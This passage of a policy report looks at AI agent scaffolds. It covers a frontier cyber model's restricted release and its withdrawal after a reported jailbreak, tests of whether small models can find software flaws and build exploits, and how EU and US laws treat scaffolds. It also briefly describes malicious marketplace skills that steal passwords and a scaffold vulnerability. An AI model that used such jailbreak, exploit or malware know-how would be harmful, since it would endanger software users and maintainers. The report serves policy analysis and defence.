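Anthropic gave access to the model through a programme described in *Project Glasswing*. The partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also took part. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits so that participants could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. According to a statement Willison quotes, Anthropic also wanted to develop safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs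 before it offered such models widely.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Organisations that already had access received Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards.

Three days later, Anthropic had to withdraw both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an order on 12 June to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and could comply only by disabling the models for every customer. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a jailbreak. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the controls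 on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that global access had returned.

For more than two weeks, no scaffold, however good, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Anthropic. The episode shows that a lab can completely withdraw a hosted model, and that a government can make that decision for the lab.

### Whether smaller models could do the same

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June. It distinguished finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On an index of about fifteen security tests, most of them on exploits, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some commentators had judged the two models equal, partly because early tests used an unfinished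 version of Mythos.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were spending far more on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with an equal budget. In curl, a software library that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier systems were already very good at finding flaws. But curl may instead have had few flaws left to find, in which case we could infer little from the result about software that has had less scrutiny.

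The main claim that smaller models could match Mythos comes from AISLE, a start-up with its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small or cheap models the piece of code that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, one of Mythos's best-known discoveries. All eight noticed the flaw, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

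Fort, who founded AISLE, had already picked out the relevant code and told the models what it did, which is a large part of the work. He acknowledged that this didn't test whether they could find the flaw unaided or build an attack. After an outsider raised another objection, he also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one was right in all three runs. Three reported a flaw every time, so the fact that they flagged the original code is weak evidence that they can recognize a real flaw.

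His follow-up, *System Over Model*, removed some of this help. Fort wrote a simple scaffold that has a small model examine every file in a codebase and then review its own findings several times. It searched about 35,000 FreeBSD files, and hundreds of possible flaws remained after the reviews. Fort checked the 30 to 40 highest-ranked flaws with coding assistants, and some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The model calls cost less than $100 for the whole project.

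That price leaves out the reviewers' time, which is the scarcer resource. If only one file in a hundred produced a false alarm, 35,000 files would produce 350. The choice of model also mattered in Fort's results, although he says the advantage lies in the system rather than the model. In repeated tests on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, two of the six models found the flaw in every run, and one found it in only one run in three. The scaffold couldn't run code, so this experiment didn't test exploit development either.

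AISLE had an obvious interest in the outcome, since Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* advertises the company's full system as equal to Mythos at finding unknown flaws. Anthropic had an interest too, because a reputation for dangerous skill helps promote a model that it sells at five times the price of Opus. The organisations whose praise Epoch AI cites had received access and credits from Anthropic. The best independent evidence is therefore from the UK's AISI, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

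Restricting Mythos probably did little to stop others from finding flaws, since cheaper models in a suitable scaffold could already find some of them. The restriction did more to limit exploit development, where Mythos had a clear lead and nobody showed that a scaffold could bring other models up to its level.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the restriction hardly matters because open-weight models are catching up. If open-weight developers reproduced the Mythos jump at the usual lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI reports, they would reach its level between August and November 2026. If they stayed on the older trend, which Mythos had beaten by 7 months, they would reach it between March and June 2027. AISI warned that its figures don't predict which will happen. Either delay would give defenders time to repair a good deal of software, so "moot"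 is too strong.

### The dispute over publishing scaffolds

People concerned about AI risk disagree about whether outsiders should publish their scaffolds. In 2023 Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had started the evaluation team that became METR, argued for openness about what agents can do. He wanted evaluators to share their tasks and results, along with some details of the agents' design that were hard to separate from the results. He was more hesitant about deliberately improving agents.

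One of Christiano's reasons was the danger of sudden jumps in capabilities. If companies spend billions on training models and very little on scaffolds, easy improvements accumulate, and someone who later makes them could raise capabilities quickly. Early work on agents makes those improvements while models are still weak. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day this way would slow it by about half a day later, because the easy gains would already have been made. He also guessed that a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much later, when researchers and governments could study more powerful systems. Under those guesses, losing one day now and gaining half a day later cancel out (−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0). The net effect then depends on the benefits of better public knowledge of capabilities, which he put at 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress, though he called this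 a wild guess.

He also thought that agents built from readable steps were safer than models trained end to end, because people could see what each step was for. A critic replied that labs would soon train agents end to end on complicated tasks anyway, and the readable steps would lose importance. Others feared that publishing better agents would intensify the race between labs and give dangerous abilities to people who could not have built such agents themselves.

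By 2026 the evidence supported parts of each position. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, which showed that large hidden gains existed, and publishing them let everyone correct their estimates. But years of public work on scaffolds did not prevent the jump in capability with Mythos. Anthropic attributes that model's security skills to its general ability with software, and Fort describes the scaffold Anthropic used as close to what others in the field had already built. Open work on agents can reduce surprises from scaffolds, but it can't do this for gains that come from training.

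The critic was largely right about training. Labs have trained models to reason at length and to work inside particular scaffolds, but agents still act through commands that people can read.

The effect on the race is harder to establish, because the labs adopted public designs that they might soon have developed themselves. Christiano made a similar point about chain of thought, which several GPT-3 users discovered within two months of the model's release.

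Some evidence now supports fears about the spread of dangerous abilities, though most of it comes from open-weight models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Defenders use such models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. A critic quoted there thinks the benefit is overstated, because hospitals can't change tactics within a week as criminal groups can.

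Fort published his flaw-finding scaffold because he argued that maintainers need it, but attackers can download it just as easily. The case for openness is strongest for general scaffolds and test results. It is weaker for scaffolds specialised for attacks, because an evaluator can publish the score and share the code only with other evaluators and the people who can fix the flaws. Christiano's argument is mostly about information on capabilities, so it doesn't require publishing an attack tool.

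### What a developer can take back

| Release choice | Can the developer reverse it? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for selected partners | Yes, within hours | Anything they have already made with the model |
| Hosted access for everyone | Yes, at a cost to customers | The same, from many more people |
| Prices and terms | Yes | Users may have moved to another lab |
| A published scaffold | No | Copies, which still need a model |
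| Published weights | No | Copies that people can run, modify and retrain |

Withdrawing a hosted model stops new use, but anyone who has already used it to find a flaw still knows about that flaw. Withdrawal also works only while the weights stay secret, so a theft would have nearly the same effect as publishing them.

These differences change how much safety margin a developer should leave for future scaffolds. Suppose a model scores 45 on a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 60, and new scaffolds add 4 points a year. A lab that hosts the model and retests it every six months needs a margin of only 2 points, because it can add safeguards or withdraw the model if a later test goes badly. If the lab publishes the weights, people may still be using the model in four years, when scaffolds would have added 16 points and raised its score to 61. The model would therefore pass only if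 the lab hosted it, even before any allowance for retraining.

The margin a developer leaves for future scaffolds needs to last only until someone else releases an equally dangerous open-weight model, since people often won't bother with a four-year-old model when better ones are free. But if every developer relies on the next one's release to make its own model obsolete, none of them will allow for future scaffolds. It is safer to host a model first, watch what outsiders build around it for some months, and then decide whether to release the weights. By then the developer would know some of the scaffolds it previously had to guess at.

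## Laws aimed at model developers

Since August 2025, the European Union has required some of the testing and monitoring that labs used to do voluntarily, and California and New York have passed laws with similar aims. All three laws apply to whoever trains a model, and whether a model is covered depends mainly on how much compute was used to train it. Writing a scaffold uses no training compute, so its author can change what a model does without taking on any of the legal duties of a model developer.

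### The thresholds

The laws measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. The EU figures below come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), California's from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and New York's from the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

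| Law | Models or companies covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²³ FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or chosen by the Commission | The same |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
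| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The lower EU threshold is only a guide, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP just to transcribe speech would not count as general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

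In California, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

New York first defined large developers by their spending on compute, with thresholds of $5 million for one model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's revenue test. They also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both states' laws could still face a federal challenge. The same firm's *New York Enacts RAISE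 Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order telling federal agencies to contest state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard."

### One volunteer's scaffold

Suppose a volunteer publishes a free scaffold on GitHub that raises a hosted model's score on a set of security tasks from 30% to 60%. The lab trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so all three laws cover the model.

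Under EU law, the volunteer might count as a "downstream modifier", someone other than the original provider who changes a general-purpose model. The Commission treats a modifier as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Here that threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP, and the scaffold used no training compute.

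Even retraining rarely comes close to the threshold. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If a company fine-tuned an open-weight model of the same size with 1% of its original compute, it would use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 3% of the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Those that do have to document only their own changes, but they also take on the systemic-risk duties if the original model posed systemic risk.

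If a modifier doesn't know the compute used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the test sets the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company in the example would be just below that threshold, so a lab's secrecy about its training can bring its customers much closer to being regulated.

The Commission justifies the one-third test partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. The same could be true of a scaffold that doubles a score on security tasks. But under the guidelines, control over a model's weights is an important sign of who is modifying it, and the volunteer doesn't control the weights. The Commission would therefore probably not treat the volunteer as a modifier, although its guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court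 of Justice can settle the question.

The American laws are clearer about the volunteer. California's duties fall on a person who has trained or started training a frontier model, which the volunteer has not done, and New York defines a frontier developer in much the same way, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's text is harder to apply to someone who retrains an open-weight frontier model. It counts the computing power used for both the original training run and later changes, but also requires that the person has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold.

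The lab may still have legal duties when people use the scaffold to cause harm. California's law excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Suppose someone runs the volunteer's scaffold unsupervised and it carries out a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. If the risk was foreseeable and the model contributed materially, the lab would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. The volunteer could report it to the state but would not have to.

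### When a scaffold is an AI system

The EU has one set of rules for models and another for AI systems, the products people build from models. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so both sets of rules apply. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in April that the Act covers agents mainly as general-purpose AI systems.

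The volunteer, though, published only a scaffold, which each user connects to a model. It isn't clear whether the code alone is an AI system. If it isn't, the provider may be whoever combines it with a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation is a provider if it develops an interactive system in-house and puts it into service for its own use under its own name. A firm that connects the scaffold to a model and runs it as its own assistant could fit that description.

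Even if the code is an AI system, the volunteer may not have placed it on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. That definition probably excludes a hobbyist with no business but includes a start-up that gives away a scaffold to attract customers.

The Act also exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they involve prohibited practices, have high-risk uses or fall under the transparency rules. The law firm William Fry notes that the transparency rules apply in full to open-source systems.

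Volunteers could fall under the exception for high-risk uses without expecting to. High-risk systems include certain ones for recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and a system's classification under the Act depends on the purpose its provider states. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), draft guidance from May 2026 treats a system presented as broadly applicable as intended for high-risk uses unless they are excluded. Many scaffolds' web pages advertise an agent that can do almost anything. If the final guidance keeps this reading, a sentence ruling out high-risk uses could determine whether a free project has to meet the full requirements. Developers have time to add that sentence, because the requirements don't apply until December 2027 for the listed uses, or August 2028 for safety components in products.

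The exemption for open-source models frees developers from documenting the model and appointing an EU representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. It doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so a ban on commercial use disqualifies it. Charging for access also disqualifies the model, but a developer can sell optional plugins or support.

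These distinctions are hard for a small project to apply to itself. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. It has also planned guidance on responsibilities along the supply chain and on what counts as a substantial modification, according to its page *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### What training compute leaves out

The Commission's count includes all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating private training data. It leaves out the compute used to run the model afterwards. When OpenAI changed two settings for the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, the score rose but the training compute stayed the same.

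The compute-equivalent gains described earlier can raise a model's performance without changing its legal category. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. With a scaffold that provides a gain of 5, it performs on some tasks like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold. The Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk, and says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. Any new duties would then fall on the model's provider.

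Besides scaffolds, the laws leave a gap for distillation, the common practice of training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Developers don't have to count the compute that trained the larger model, so a small model can gain some of a frontier model's ability and stay under the compute limit.

The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and it can change the thresholds or add benchmarks. California's Department of Technology must also recommend any updates to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027. But adding a benchmark wouldn't be enough, because a model's score depends on the scaffold used in the test. A legal threshold of 50% on the security tasks would cover the volunteer's model with one scaffold but not the other. The law would have to specify which scaffold to use and be updated as better ones appeared.

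### The case for regulating the model anyway

Defenders of these laws can accept all of this and still argue that laws should regulate the model. Every scaffold needs a model, and while thousands of people write agent software, very few companies can train a frontier model, so a regulator can realistically inspect them. A lab that hosts its model can also block a dangerous use whatever scaffold the user has chosen.

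Compute also has a practical advantage as a regulatory measure, because developers can estimate it before training begins. EU providers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Scaffold developers could not give such notice, because a scaffold's effect depends on the model and the task and may not be known until other people try it. Davidson and colleagues also warned that enhancements would be hard to govern because so many people could make them.

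This defence works well for dangerous capabilities in hosted models. It is weaker for open-weight models, which their developers can't monitor or withdraw. It also does little to prevent harm from the software around the model. For example, testing a model, however thoroughly, doesn't stop a plugin from stealing passwords.

### Rules for everyone else

Other rules could apply to the people who distribute, host or use agents. China's internet regulator has issued rules for intelligent agents, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026). The table compares the main options, some of which partly exist.

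| Rule | Who would comply | What it could catch | What it would miss | Burden on volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on deployers | Organisations that use agents in their work | Careless use, such as giving an agent needless access to customer data | Private users and criminals | None directly, though firms may ask for paperwork |
| Duties on marketplaces | Operators of skill and plugin marketplaces | Malicious or badly written add-ons | Code copied from elsewhere | Delays, and heavy costs for anyone who runs a marketplace |
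| Duties on hosts and API providers | Labs and companies that run models for others | Dangerous use through any scaffold | Models on users' own machines | Possible identity checks or loss of access |
| Incident reporting | Developers now; others if the law named them | Repeated failures, after the event | Harm that nobody notices | Small if voluntary |
| Identification of agents | Providers of agents | Agents that pass for people | Users who remove the notice | A small change to the code, or more with a registry |
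| Continuing duties on developers | Labs with the most capable models | New abilities that scaffolds bring out | Most uses of downloaded models | None |

The evidence of actual harm is strongest for marketplaces. In February 2026, Koi Security reported finding 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it checked on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw, or 12%. Most told the user to install a supposedly required program that was actually password-stealing malware. Koi sells protection against such threats, so it had an interest in the result, and the share of malicious listings is weak evidence of how many people installed them. Even so, hundreds of malicious listings in a marketplace only a few months old are a serious problem.

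Marketplace checks could stop many of these before they reached anyone. They could also protect users of several scaffolds, because nine of the eleven that Barbaste and colleagues studied use the same skill format. The study found that some registries already sort skills by level of trust. But automatic checks have limits, since a skill may consist of ordinary English. An instruction to upload a folder could be a backup or a theft, depending on who owns the destination.

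A marketplace rule would also not cover much of what outsiders make. Huntley's loop spread as one line of code in a blog post, and agents such as Hermes can write their own skills. The rule would not limit capability either, because a skill that makes an agent much better at breaking into networks may contain no malware.

The EU's AI rules currently place few obligations on marketplaces. The provider of a model in a repository is whoever uploaded it, not the repository's operator. Hosting services that only pass on AI-generated content do not count as deployers.

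The OpenClaw scaffold itself also had a serious vulnerability, CVE-2026-25253. If a user clicked a malicious link, OpenClaw's control page could send the user's access token to an attacker, who could then run commands on the user's computer. The developers fixed it at the end of January 2026. A marketplace check would not have found this flaw, nor would any test of the model, because the model played no part in it.

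Ordinary software security rules, such as requirements to provide a private way to report faults and to fix them promptly, fit this case better. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes roughly this approach to software generally. It largely exempts non-commercial open-source projects and gives lighter duties to the foundations that support open-source products for commercial use. That division would suit scaffolds, since a foundation can run a reporting desk more easily than one volunteer.

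The EU defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. An accountancy firm that runs a volunteer's agent scaffold is therefore a deployer, but someone who uses it to sort family photographs isn't. The firm is well placed to prevent mistakes because it decides which files the agent can open, but it is unlikely to notice a hidden flaw in the code. Many of OpenClaw's early users ran it at home, where deployers' duties would not apply.

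Laws aimed at hosts and API providers could reach many tools through a few services. The jailbreak sellers described earlier, for example, relied on only eight underlying services. A host sees the requests and the model's replies whichever scaffold is used, so it can look for signs of an attack without reviewing anyone's code.

A host may not know which scaffold it is dealing with. Pi has disguised itself as Claude Code, and an attacker's scaffold could do the same. Strict duties would also give hosts a reason to refuse unfamiliar software, and a lab that sells its own scaffold already has a commercial reason to refuse it. A right to appeal a ban would help volunteers more than an exemption from the rule, because the rule would apply only to hosts.

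**Incident reporting.** California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The thefts on ClawHub fall far below those thresholds. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, and includes a single death, serious damage to property and serious security breaches of the model. In California, a report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the lab's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to name the scaffold, but adding that would take a developer almost no work and would help investigators see whether several incidents involved the same software.

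**Identification.** Since August 2026, the EU has required providers to design agents that interact with people to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, the agent should disclose this whenever an interaction is reasonably likely, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). For example, an agent that books a table by message would have to say that it is an AI acting for a particular customer.

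The rule requires little of people who write coding scaffolds. The European Commission regards it as obvious that a coding assistant is an AI, and one of its FAQs says that source code falls outside the separate duty to mark AI-generated content. For a messaging agent, a default instruction may be enough to comply. Anyone can delete that instruction from an open-source program, so the rule mainly changes the behavior of people who are willing to follow it.

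**Continuing duties.** The EU already has the most useful rule for the volunteer's scaffold. Providers of models with systemic risk must continuously assess and reduce those risks from the start of the main training run until the model is no longer in use. A public scaffold that doubles a model's score on security tasks is clearly relevant to that assessment, even though the lab didn't write it. The EU Code's elicitation standard also encourages signatories to take such scaffolds into account.

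California's law is weaker on this point. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and it decides what counts as substantial. A scaffold built by outsiders doesn't modify the model, so it wouldn't trigger a report. The developer must also review its overall plan once a year, but it could do that without testing the model in any new scaffold.

The cost of monitoring new scaffolds falls on companies that can afford it, and volunteers can keep publishing them without permission. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. But recalling an open-weight model would stop only its official distribution.
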